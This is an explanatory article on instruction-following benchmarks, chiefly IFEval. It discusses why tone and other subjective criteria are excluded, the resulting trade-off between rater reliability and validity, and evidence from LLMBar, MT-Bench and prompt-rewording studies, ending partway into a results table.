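# Leaving emotional tone and other subjective criteria out of instruction-following benchmarks: what it gains in reliability and costs in validity

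## What do instruction-following benchmarks measure, and what makes a criterion subjective?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. An instruction-following benchmark tests whether the reply does what the prompt asks. It consists of a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for scoring the replies, and it usually produces a single score, such as the share of prompts on which a model met every requirement. Researchers use these scores to decide which changes to a model count as improvements.

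Most benchmarks score answers by comparisons that a computer can make exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used scoring by another language model and 13.0% used ratings by people, with some combining methods. Exact matching works well for a sum or a multiple-choice question but poorly for a letter, which has no single correct version. Many instruction-following benchmarks, including the widely cited IFEval, therefore score requirements such as length, format and compulsory words, and leave out tone, warmth and style, on which readers disagree. Whether that is a good choice depends on what kind of requirement is left out and on how leaving it out affects the benchmark's reliability and validity.

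### One prompt, taken apart

A prompt might ask for a condolence message to a colleague whose mother, Maria, has died, and require that it stay under 80 words, mention Maria by name, and be warm but not effusive. A single overall score would not show which requirement the message failed, so evaluators often split a prompt into constraints, each a single requirement, and turn each constraint into a yes/no question. In *CoPrompter*, Joshi, Shahid and colleagues (2024) built a tool that does this for people who write prompts professionally. A language model breaks the prompt into its smallest instructions, rewrites each as a question with an expected answer, and tags it by how it could be checked. Of the 28 professionals they surveyed, 64% said their typical prompts contained five to ten instructions, and more than half also wrote longer ones.

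For the condolence message the list might run as follows.

| Question about the message | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does it have fewer than 80 words? | A word counter |
| Does the name "Maria" appear? | A text search |
| Does it treat Maria as the person who died? | Reading it |
| Does it address a colleague? | Reading it |
| Is it warm? | Interpretation |
| Does it stop short of being effusive? | Interpretation |

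Length and the presence of the name are verifiable constraints, meaning that a simple deterministic program, the checker, can confirm them. Counting words still requires a convention, since "mother-in-law" can count as one word or three. Once the convention is in the code, everyone who runs the checker on the same message gets the same count.

A text search for Maria's name can't check whether the message treats her as the person who died. A reply that opens "Dear Maria, I was so sorry to hear about your mother" passes the search but offers condolences to the dead woman. Anyone who has read the prompt can see that this is a mistake and not a matter of taste. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) distinguishes syntactic objectivity, which covers things like format and word counts, from semantic objectivity, which covers what is true or false but takes reading comprehension to establish.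 A program therefore can't check some objective criteria, and a benchmark limited to what a program can confirm leaves them out along with the subjective ones.

Checking some constraints takes both interpretation and counting. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a response whose conclusion must stay under 50 words. A language model finds the conclusion, then code counts its words. An instruction to keep the offer of help in the condolence message under ten words would work the same way. Leaving the counting to code makes sense because language models that Shergadwala used as judges kept giving the same verdict on a word limit while citing different word counts to support it.

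"Warm but not effusive" is a subjective criterion, meaning that competent readers can disagree about whether a text meets it and no agreed standard settles who is right. For example, two readers can both understand the sentence "my heart breaks for you", yet one finds it warm while the other, who imagines it passing between coworkers who aren't close, finds it effusive.

Some disagreement of this kind comes from loose wording, and it shrinks when the person who wrote the prompt says more. Joshi and colleagues point out that a "concise summary" may mean two or three lines in one setting and ten to fifteen in another. Their tool shows the prompt writer several readings of each subjective criterion, with good and bad examples, so that she can pick one. "Concise" can then become a line count. "Warm" is harder to specify, because readers may still disagree about whether the result is warm even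 if she forbids exclamation marks and asks for a kind word about Maria.

### Countable signs of tone

Some parts of tone have signs that can be counted. The two workplace applications in Shergadwala's study, one drafting performance reviews and the other career statements, came with requirements such as using at least one first-person pronoun and avoiding absolute words like "always" and "never". A word search can check these features of style. Questions such as whether the text "demonstrates empathy" remained on the subjective list. For the condolence message, a program could count exclamation marks and intensifiers such as "utterly" or "so very", and flag a message with too many as effusive.

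*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, adapted from political science and other social sciences, for turning an abstract quality into counts of this kind without losing track of what the counts mean. The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept narrows this to an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. Measurement instruments, such as instructions for human annotators or scoring rules, are based on that definition, and they produce the measurements.

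Their worked example is text that demeans social groups, a quality about as contestable as warmth. They first choose which groups to consider and pick a definition from the research literature. They then look to fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for language patterns that mark demeaning text, like equating a group with an animal or a disease. A variable records how often each pattern occurs in a passage, and the score is the sum of these variables.

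The list of patterns determines what the score captures. Wallach and colleagues describe how members of the chosen groups might object that the list omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational", a word that no list of insults would contain. Counting exclamation marks and intensifiers has the same weakness. "We regret to learn of the passing of Maria" contains neither, so it passes as not effusive, but it is cold and impersonal. Listing the signs does make the choice of them explicit, so people who know nothing about programming can dispute it. Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a vague concept to an instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in the scoring.

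Some countable features need a human reader, rather than a program, to identify them, such as sentences that compare people to animals. Wallach and colleagues discuss at some length whether that reader should be a sociolinguist, a member of the group concerned or a trained crowdworker.

### Reliability, and agreement beyond chance

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another rater makes it. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article on educational and psychological testing, lists the sampling of tasks, occasions and scorers as the traditional sources of error. All three occur in benchmarks:

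- *Test items.* A model that does well on condolence messages may do worse on complaints, so a different sample of prompts gives a different score.
- *Repeated runs.* The same model can write a different message each time it receives the same prompt. Shergadwala cites experiments in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across identical runs, even with the models set to be as deterministic as possible.
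- *Raters.* Two people may disagree about the same message, and so may two runs of the same LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's response.

A checker removes the variation between raters but not the other two sources of variation, so a benchmark made up entirely of verifiable constraints can still rank two close models differently from one week to the next. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A reliable checker can also be wrong. For example, a word counter with a bug that skips the last line will make the same mistake every time.

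For raters the obvious statistic is the percentage of cases on which they agree, and it misleads. Two raters who each answer "yes" 80% of the time will agree on 68% of cases by luck alone, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68; *Measurement in Health and Disease* makes the point about doctors judging whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p* for the observed proportion of agreement and *pₑ* for the proportion expected by chance,

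κ = (*p* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Martin Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* has an artificial example that carries over easily to tone. Suppose Anna and Ben each read the same 100 condolence messages and mark 20 as effusive. They both mark 10 of the same messages and both leave 70 unmarked, so they agree on 80 out of 100. Chance alone would give 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.37. If Ben is replaced by Carl, who never marks anything, Carl also agrees with Anna on 80 messages, but chance agreement is now 80% too, so kappa is 0.

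Kappa depends on how common each answer is, and this defect matters for tone. Bland gives a formula for two raters who are each right with a fixed probability. If both are right 90% of the time and half the messages are effusive, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are effusive, the same raters get 0.25. A low kappa on a rare fault may therefore be poor evidence that the raters were careless, and Shergadwala prefers Gwet's AC1 for this reason. Bland's calculation also assumes that each message has a right answer, which is in doubt when the question is whether a message is too effusive.

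Agreement is also hard to reach on more technical questions. In the study by Bean and colleagues, pairs of experts independently answered questions about the methods and claims of 46 benchmark papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a statistic closely related to kappa.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claims people make from it. Messick treats it as a property of what scores mean and how people use them, not of the test itself. A record of how often a model stays under 80 words is good evidence that it keeps to length limits, but poor evidence that it writes good condolence messages.

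One of the two main threats to validity that Messick names is construct under-representation, which occurs when a test omits part of the construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. A benchmark that scores the condolence prompt only on length and whether the name appears would give "Maria died. Sorry." full marks. If its builders report that score as instruction following, they have left out an instruction that the user wrote.

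The other threat, construct-irrelevant variance, arises when scores reflect something the test isn't meant to measure. For example, raters who mistake length for warmth will give long messages high marks for tone. Messick describes this as excess *reliable* variance. If all the raters share the habit, they will agree closely with one another, and kappa will not reveal the problem. Leaving tone out of a benchmark avoids this contamination but narrows what the benchmark tests.

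What belongs to the construct is open to argument. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which looks like contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, warmth would be irrelevant to a benchmark meant to measure only obedience to formatting rules. But if a benchmark is described as measuring instruction following, it is hard to see why "be warm" is less of an instruction than "under 80 words". Whether tone belongs therefore depends largely on what the benchmark is said to measure. Bean and colleagues advise builders to state the scope of what they measure and acknowledge any aspects they exclude. A benchmark that left out tone would still not measure it, but readers would no longer assume that it did. Only 53.4% of the papers in their review presented any evidence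 that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

### How a noisier measure can be the more valid one

It is tempting to treat reliability as something to secure first, with validity to follow. The arithmetic is less simple. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published the idea behind it: an observed score is a true score plus an error, and the error weakens every correlation the score enters into. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, counts that paper among the founding statements of classical test theory. The resulting attenuation formula, in the form that *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives, is

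observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The true correlation is the correlation between the two error-free scores. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences. One can estimate it by correlating two equivalent measurements of the same things. It is related to kappa but is a different quantity.

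Suppose we want to predict how helpful people find a model's replies, and assume for simplicity that we can measure helpfulness with a reliability of 1. A checker also has a reliability of 1 when it scores a fixed set of replies. If the property it checks has a true correlation of 0.5 with helpfulness, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(1 × 1) = 0.5. Now suppose a tone rating has a reliability of 0.49, and tone itself has a true correlation of 0.9 with helpfulness. The observed correlation is then 0.9 × √(0.49 × 1) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The tone rating predicts helpfulness better than the checker does, even though more than half of the variation in the rating is noise.

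These figures are invented, and in real data either the checker or the tone rating could have the higher correlation with helpfulness. Measuring helpfulness imperfectly would not change which is higher, because it shrinks both correlations by the same factor. With a reliability of 0.64 for helpfulness, the correlations would be 0.40 for the checker and 0.50 for the tone rating.

Repeated measurement can also improve the tone rating but not the checker. Running the checker again cannot raise its correlation with helpfulness above 0.5, because it has no rating error to remove. Averaging four tone raters of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the rating's reliability to about 0.79 and its correlation with helpfulness to 0.80. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share, and the formula does not account for such a bias because it treats error as random.

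With these true correlations, the tone rating predicts helpfulness better than the checker only while the rating's reliability exceeds (0.5 / 0.9)², or about 0.31. At a reliability of 0.2, its correlation with helpfulness falls to 0.40, below the checker's 0.5.

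## Why did benchmark builders leave tone out?

IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval) set the pattern for benchmarks that leave tone out. A team made up mostly of Google researchers released it in November 2023. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and explains why it scores only what a program can verify. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark, credits IFEval as the first to make instruction following measurable.

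### The argument

The benchmark builders argue that researchers need a standard way to measure how well models follow instructions, because a model that misunderstands one could do serious harm in a hospital. But language is ambiguous, and two readers can disagree about whether a model did as it was told. When a model is asked to "write with a funny tone", or to reason in detail without overexplaining, they write that "the underlying standard is greatly unclear".

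Zhou and colleagues note that human evaluation is slow and expensive, and that it is hard to reproduce because different annotators may reach different verdicts. A language model can score replies automatically, but the scores are misleading if the model judges poorly. A program that counts sentences avoids these problems. They therefore restrict the benchmark to constraints that a program can check, which they call "verifiable instructions".

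The complaints about judges apply to those available in 2023, and cheaper raters or better models would weaken them. But the complaint that tone has no clear standard would still apply even if judges were free and never got tired.

The remedy also excludes more than the argument requires, because it drops objective criteria that can only be checked by reading the text, such as whether a condolence message correctly identifies who died. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) identifies another omission, which is instructions about how the model works, such as "read each file individually." The finished text looks the same whether or not the model followed them.

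### How the team built the prompts

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Reply entirely in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Write at least, around or at most so many words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly so many bullet points |
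| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering |
| Letter case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose these types because they thought each was either easy to verify or common in real applications, so a type could be included just because it was easy to verify. They report no survey of what users ask for, and they plan to make the constraints more like real use in later work.

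Pasting constraints onto a request such as "write an essay" would have produced contradictions, like five paragraphs in under 20 words. It would also have repeated the same wording so often that a high score might show only that a model was good with that wording. To reduce both problems the team built the prompts in four steps:

1. They generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each.
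2. They gave a language model a few worked examples and had it identify illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They used the same technique to rephrase each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

This left 541 prompts, some of which do mention tone. One example from Zhou and colleagues asks for a funny, memorable name for an invented time zone, containing the word "time", and tells the model to repeat the request before answering. The sample reply passes: it repeats the request, proposes "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and explains why this is funny. The same reply with a dull name containing "time" would also have passed, because none of the 25 instruction types covers funniness. Another example asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The checker tests only the word count, not whether the answer is correct.

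Prompts like the time-zone one, then, include a tone requirement that IFEval doesn't score. *LIFT* makes the same criticism more generally, saying that the metric doesn't reflect the main task.

### One response through the checker

Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", an example Zhou and colleagues use. The model opens with the line "Sure, here it is:", writes the email and ends with `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. Many programs display text between these asterisks in bold.

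The strict score applies the checker to the response exactly as the model wrote it. The checker records a failure because asterisks interrupt the phrase required at the end. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a false negative, since the model more or less followed the prompt.

They therefore compute a loose score as well. It uses three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line (in case it is an introduction) and removing the last line (in case it is a pleasantry such as "Hope it helps."). The program can apply or skip each edit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the unchanged one. The response passes if any version does:

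loose(response, constraint) = true if strict(versionₜ, constraint) = true for at least one *t* from 1 to 8

| What the program removes | How the text now ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `P.S. **I do like the cake**` | Fail |
| Asterisks | `P.S. I do like the cake` | Pass |
| First line | `P.S. **I do like the cake**` | Fail |
| Last line | The body of the email | Fail |
| Asterisks and first line | `P.S. I do like the cake` | Pass |
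| Asterisks and last line | The body of the email | Fail |
| First and last lines | The body of the email | Fail |
| All three | The body of the email | Fail |

Two versions pass, so the response counts as correct on the loose score. If the model had added "Hope it helps." below the postscript, only versions with both the asterisks and the last line removed would have passed, which is why the program tries combinations.

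Loose scoring also passes some responses that break the instruction. An 85-word condolence message exceeds an 80-word limit, but if its first line has ten words, the version without that line has 75 and passes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

They also concede that very few constraints are completely verifiable. The person who asked for the postscript might not mind bold type, or might be pasting the email into a system that displays the asterisks. The checker can't distinguish these cases. Its designers decided in advance how to score them, as they did with the convention for counting words, so the measurement still depends partly on human judgement.

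### From verdicts to a score

Each verdict counts towards two kinds of average. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a maintained version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, illustrates them with a prompt that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted sections. If a model writes only 280 words but meets the other two constraints, prompt-level accuracy counts the whole prompt as failed. Instruction-level accuracy pools the constraints from all prompts, so this response adds two successes and one failure.

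Prompt-level scores tend to be lower because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt. If a model met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all three on about 73% (0.9³) of three-constraint prompts.

Each of the two averages has a strict and a loose version, which makes four scores. The scores for the two models that the team tested in 2023 are now of historical interest only.

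| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

GPT-4's score rises by more than eight points between the first row and the last, and PaLM 2 S's by sixteen, although each model's responses are the same. An "IFEval score" is therefore ambiguous unless the metric is named. Inspect Evals reports a "final accuracy" that averages all four, which for GPT-4 would be 81.3%. That average is convenient for ranking models, but it is neither the share of prompts nor the share of instructions that a model followed.

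### What the argument supports

The argument supports the narrow claim that IFEval cheaply and repeatably measures how often a model obeys constraints that a program can check. The benchmark's title implies a broader claim, as does the conclusion of the 2023 paper, where Zhou and colleagues describe an "unbiased" way to evaluate instruction-following ability.

The broad claim follows from the narrow one only if models that obey countable constraints also obey other constraints. The difficulty of scoring tone is a reason to leave it out, but it doesn't show that word counts can stand in for it. The two abilities could still go together, since a model that attends closely to a prompt might do well on both. Testing this would require the subjective ratings that the team set out to avoid, and they report none.

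A model can earn points on IFEval without giving sensible replies. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) tested a hypothetical model that answers every prompt with "AAA". It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, because "AAA" passes any check for no commas, no forbidden words or fewer than 487 words. The result matters less for strong models, because writing "AAA" can't earn a score of 90. But 300 words about gardening, with no commas and three highlighted headings, would pass every check on the prompt about Raymond III.

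Even the narrow claim needs qualification. Zhou and Shbita cite experiments by Dong and colleagues in which rewording the prompts or reordering their constraints cut IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. IFEval's 2023 rephrasing step varied the wording from one prompt to the next, but each prompt still appears in only one form, so a model may do well on the published wording and worse on an equivalent request. This problem comes from the sample of prompts, and a perfect checker would not fix it.

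Researchers nevertheless treat the IFEval score as a measure of instruction following in general. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), which compares ways of selecting training examples, accurately describes IFEval as a test of verifiable constraints and averages its four scores. Models trained on higher-quality subsets did worse on IFEval than a model trained on all the data, so the paper concludes that instruction following depends more on the coverage of the training data than on its quality. That may well be right for word limits and keywords, but the experiment provides little evidence about tone, where carefully written examples could plausibly matter more.

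*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) repeats part of the 2023 reasoning. It uses IFEval to avoid the pitfalls of LLM judges and explains that the benchmark checks length, keywords and format. It then reports that its model had "materially stronger instruction-following" than its rivals. The pitfalls of LLM judges justify choosing IFEval, but the result still applies only to the kinds of instructions IFEval checks.

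*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) takes a more careful approach. It uses IFEval for instructions that code can verify. For the rest, it adds FollowBench, which includes constraints on style and relies on an LLM judge. All of Zhou and colleagues' objections to judges apply to the FollowBench score, but readers can see the two kinds of result separately.

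### A common choice

IFEval's builders were following a strong preference in the field. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. It was the only scoring method in 40.7%, while LLM judges were the only method in 3.1% and human ratings in 1.8%. Exact scoring is clearly normal, but many of these benchmarks test things like arithmetic, so we can't tell from these figures how often builders dropped a subjective criterion to make exact scoring possible.

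Reviewers also classed 253 of the 445 benchmarks, a majority, as measuring only a subset of the quality their papers defined. They judged the papers' claims to be consistent with those definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. On this evidence, builders seldom claim more than their own definitions allow. But a paper that defined its subject too broadly would pass that check, and the review did not cover later papers that borrow a benchmark and describe it in their own words.

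Bean and colleagues call GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for grade school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity where people read the score as a measure of logical reasoning. To prevent such misreadings, they recommend stating a benchmark's scope and acknowledging what it excludes, and Zhou and Shbita recommend much the same. This advice would suit IFEval too. Zhou and colleagues already do part of this by listing every constraint type and explaining why a funny tone is hard to judge, but they don't warn readers that the score doesn't measure tone.

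Where labels are subjective, Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that show how much the ratings vary, instead of exact matching or a single aggregate. They don't advise builders to drop subjective criteria. For the condolence message, following their recommendation would mean reporting, for example, that seven out of ten readers found it warm, and checking whether the other three had something in common.

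### IFEval in 2026

By 2026 the strongest models had little left to gain on IFEval. *ComplexIF* (2026), which introduces a harder test with constraints spread over several turns of a conversation, describes frontier models as near perfect on it. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The 24 models with an IFEval score had an average of about 89%, weighted towards stronger models, and the middle 80% of scores spanned less than ten points. The index combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement remains and how widely it is used, and it placed IFEval 104th of 158. IFBench, a newer benchmark with different verifiable constraints, had a weighted average of about 73%, though from only five models.

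Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are close to the ceiling and statistically indistinguishable. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with 1.96 standard errors of the difference. The five highest scores on LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard in late November 2026 were 96.8, 96.7, 96.5, 95.1 and 94.8. If each score were a simple percentage of the 541 prompts, the threshold would be

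1.96 × √((0.968 × 0.032 + 0.948 × 0.052) / 541) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points, and the actual gap is 2.0. Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious formula that shrinks the effective number of prompts, which would raise the threshold to more than 11 points. This is a rough check, since the leaderboard mixes settings and often doesn't record which of the four scores a developer used, but IFEval meets both conditions comfortably.

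Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, saturation means that models have solved the task. This is believable if IFEval is read narrowly, as a test of simple countable constraints, because the best models have nearly mastered those, at least in prompts worded like IFEval's. If IFEval is read broadly, as a test of instruction following, saturation would mean that instruction following is nearly solved. The scores can't support that conclusion, because some prompts ask for something funny and IFEval doesn't check whether the responses are funny.

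Model size also no longer predicts the score well. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gave 79.56% for a Liquid AI model with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A year later, LLM Reference listed the company's LFM3, with 1.7 billion parameters, at 96.7, ahead of LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion, at 92.4. The smaller model is unlikely to write better condolence messages. Benchmarks of this type are now used as training signals as well as tests, as *ComplexIF* notes, and this may explain part of the rise in scores.

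Many developers of small or openly released models still publish IFEval scores, among them Liquid AI, LG, the Indian company Sarvam and the Chinese company iFLYTEK. This is useful because the scores can still separate good small models from poor ones. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* compares small models that handle both images and text, and its "Instruction following" row gives IFEval scores as far apart as 32.4 and 87.9.

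## How much reliability does leaving it out gain?

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has the figures that come closest to an answer. It introduces LLMBar, a dataset for testing LLM judges. Each of the dataset's 419 instructions comes with two replies, one that follows the instruction and one that departs from it but may sound better, for example because its tone is more engaging. The judge has to pick the one that follows the instruction.

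Pairs of experts judged which reply followed the instruction on a sample of LLMBar items and agreed 94% of the time. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two earlier datasets in which people chose the reply they preferred overall. They attribute the lower figures to personal taste, such as a preference for longer answers, and say guessing would produce 50% agreement. The kappa formula gives (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88 for LLMBar, 0.32 for AlpacaFarm and 0.26 for MT-Bench. On these numbers, asking people which reply follows the instruction instead of which they prefer roughly triples agreement beyond chance.

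### Checking the comparison

MT-Bench's raters could also declare a tie, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) puts chance agreement at 33%, not 50%. That raises the chance-corrected agreement from 0.26 to about 0.45. When both raters named a winner, they agreed 81% of the time against a chance level of 50%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.62.

AlpacaFarm's figure errs in the other direction. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that one crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time, and a majority vote is more stable than one person's judgment. If every pair of replies had a right answer and each rater independently found it with the same probability, 66% agreement with a majority would correspond to about 62% agreement between two individuals, or 0.23 after correcting for chance. The task was also hard, because both replies came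 from the same model and the raters had to choose one, whereas MT-Bench compared six models of very different ability.

| Dataset | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Two experts | 94% | 50% | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench, without ties | Two people | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| MT-Bench, with ties | Two people | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| AlpacaFarm | One person and a majority of three | 66% | 50% | 0.32 |

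LLMBar still leads after these corrections, but its figure comes from only 80 items. The experts agreed on 75 of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 97%, or from 0.72 to 0.95 after correcting for chance. The experts were also co-authors of the study. Those co-authors who had put the items together did not label them, because they knew the answers, but the rest probably had more of a shared understanding of what counts as following an instruction than crowdworkers recruited online would have had.

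The choice of items matters more. The researchers drew the 100 pairs in LLMBar's Natural set from AlpacaFarm and another collection, and read each pair. They changed a pair if neither reply was objectively better or the existing label was wrong, and discarded it if it was too difficult to fix.

The other 319 pairs, the Adversarial set, each have one good reply and one decoy. To make 134 of them, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same dataset. The good reply was a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and the decoy was a more polished answer to the similar one. For a condolence prompt, a decoy made this way might be a beautifully written farewell to a retiring colleague. The researchers then tested ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate pairs, dropped any pair for which most verdicts were correct, and checked by hand that the rest had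 a clear answer. A careful reader can easily spot a reply to the wrong request, which may be why the experts agreed on 57 of 60 Adversarial items but only 18 of 20 Natural ones.

The 94% therefore describes items that researchers had already checked for a clear answer. Part of the gain over AlpacaFarm comes from this selection, part from the narrower question and part from the choice of raters. Separating these effects would require the same people to answer both questions about the same unfiltered pairs.

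Choosing which cases to count can by itself have a large effect on measured reliability. In MT-Bench, dropping ties raised corrected agreement from 0.45 to 0.62, although the raters and the question stayed the same. In one test in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which sorted items by clarity, LLM judges with a basic prompt were right on 98.1% of the "nearly agree" items and 61.8% of the "ambiguous" ones. A benchmark builder who discarded the ambiguous items would report higher accuracy without improving any judge.

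LLMBar's experts reached 94% agreement by reading, without a program to check the answers. High agreement seems to require a question with a clear answer, and code is only one way to find that answer. People could probably judge about as reliably whether a condolence message treats Maria as the person who died.

### How LLM judges score on LLMBar

A judge that guesses would score 50%. The Adversarial column shows how often judges reject a reply that sounds better but doesn't do what the prompt asked.

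| Judge | Reported in | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 2023 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 2023 | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | – | 83.4% |
| Eleven open-weight models, average | 2026 | 83.1% | 61.7% |
| The same eleven, with a new prompt and reference answers | 2026 | 86.8% | 74.9% |
| VERA, 8 billion parameters | 2026 | – | 65.0% |
| VERA, 14 billion parameters | 2026 | – | 70.2% |

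The best prompt for GPT-4 gave it general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, and had it write its own criteria and answer before judging. The Claude score comes from *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (2025). In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On the Adversarial set, these judges gained 13 points from a new prompt that included a reference answer by the stronger GPT-4o. The researchers' own prompt without a reference answer already scored 67.8%, so the reference answer accounts for only about half of the gain.

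*VERA* (2026) describes small models trained specifically as judges, and even the larger one scores below GPT-4's 2023 result. The later rows show that an inexpensive judge can still choose a polished reply that answers the wrong request, even when experts find the right choice clear. They don't show that progress has stopped, since most of them describe small or older models and none describes a leading model of late 2026.

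### What disagreement costs a benchmark

Agreement between raters describes single verdicts. A benchmark reports an average over hundreds of verdicts, and random mistakes do less damage to an average.

Suppose model A's condolence messages are warm 80% of the time and model B's 70%. Suppose also that each rater misjudges one message in five, at random and in either direction. Two such raters would agree on 68% of messages, not far from the AlpacaFarm figure. With one rater per message, the models' expected scores would be

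A: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

B: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

The ranking is still right, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to six. The benchmark needs about 3.4 times as many prompts to detect the gap as confidently as it would with a faultless scorer. The added expense is substantial, but builders can solve the problem by paying for more prompts or more raters.

The example assumes that raters' mistakes are random and, like Bland's calculation, that each message has a right answer. If raters confuse length with warmth and model B writes longer messages, B may score higher, and extra prompts will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

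### Errors that remain with a checker

A checking program always gives the same result for the same reply, but that result can be wrong. GPT-4's 2023 score on IFEval was 76.89% under strict scoring and 79.30% under loose scoring, which ignores things like bold type around a required phrase. Two reasonable programs therefore gave opposite results for the same reply on 13 of the 541 prompts.

If we treat the two programs as raters, their kappa is 0.93, only a little above the 0.88 of LLMBar's experts. Even that overstates their reliability, because the loose program runs the strict one on edited copies of the reply. Any mistake in the strict program's rule for counting words would affect both without lowering their agreement.

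Sampling error comes on top of this, since the 541 prompts are only a small sample of those that someone could have written. For a score of 76.89%, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.7689 × 0.2311 / 541) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points either way. GPT-4 could easily have scored 74% or 80% on another 541 prompts of the same kind. The margin shrinks near the ceiling, to about 1.8 points for a score of 95%, but halving it at any given score takes four times as many prompts.

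Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If the two models get different verdicts on 10% of the prompts, the margin on a small difference between their scores is about 2.7 points. Leaving tone out doesn't reduce any of these margins, since a benchmark of tone with 541 prompts would have similar ones.

### Rewording the prompts

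Scores also depend on how a prompt happens to express a request. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this by turning each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten. This is the study behind the 61.8% drop that Zhou and Shbita cite. Each group has the original and nine "cousin prompts", which a language model wrote in three ways:

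- *Rephrasing.* Three cousins ask for the same thing in different words. "Write a blog post" becomes "Write a blog-style article", still with at least 400 words.
- *Distraction.* Three add a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the checker ignores.
- *Reconfiguration.* Three change the details, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. Where a constraint has no adjustable details, they change the task around it.

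A language model with the checker's code in its prompt then screened the cousin prompts for mistakes. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. It also flagged some of IFEval's original prompts. Dong and colleagues found that many of these were flawed or ambiguous, and corrected those before testing 46 models.

They gave a model credit for a group only if it passed all ten prompts. The columns below for the three kinds of change use the same rule, but each covers only the original prompt and its three cousins of that kind.

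| Model | Original only | Rephrasing | Distraction | Reconfiguration | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
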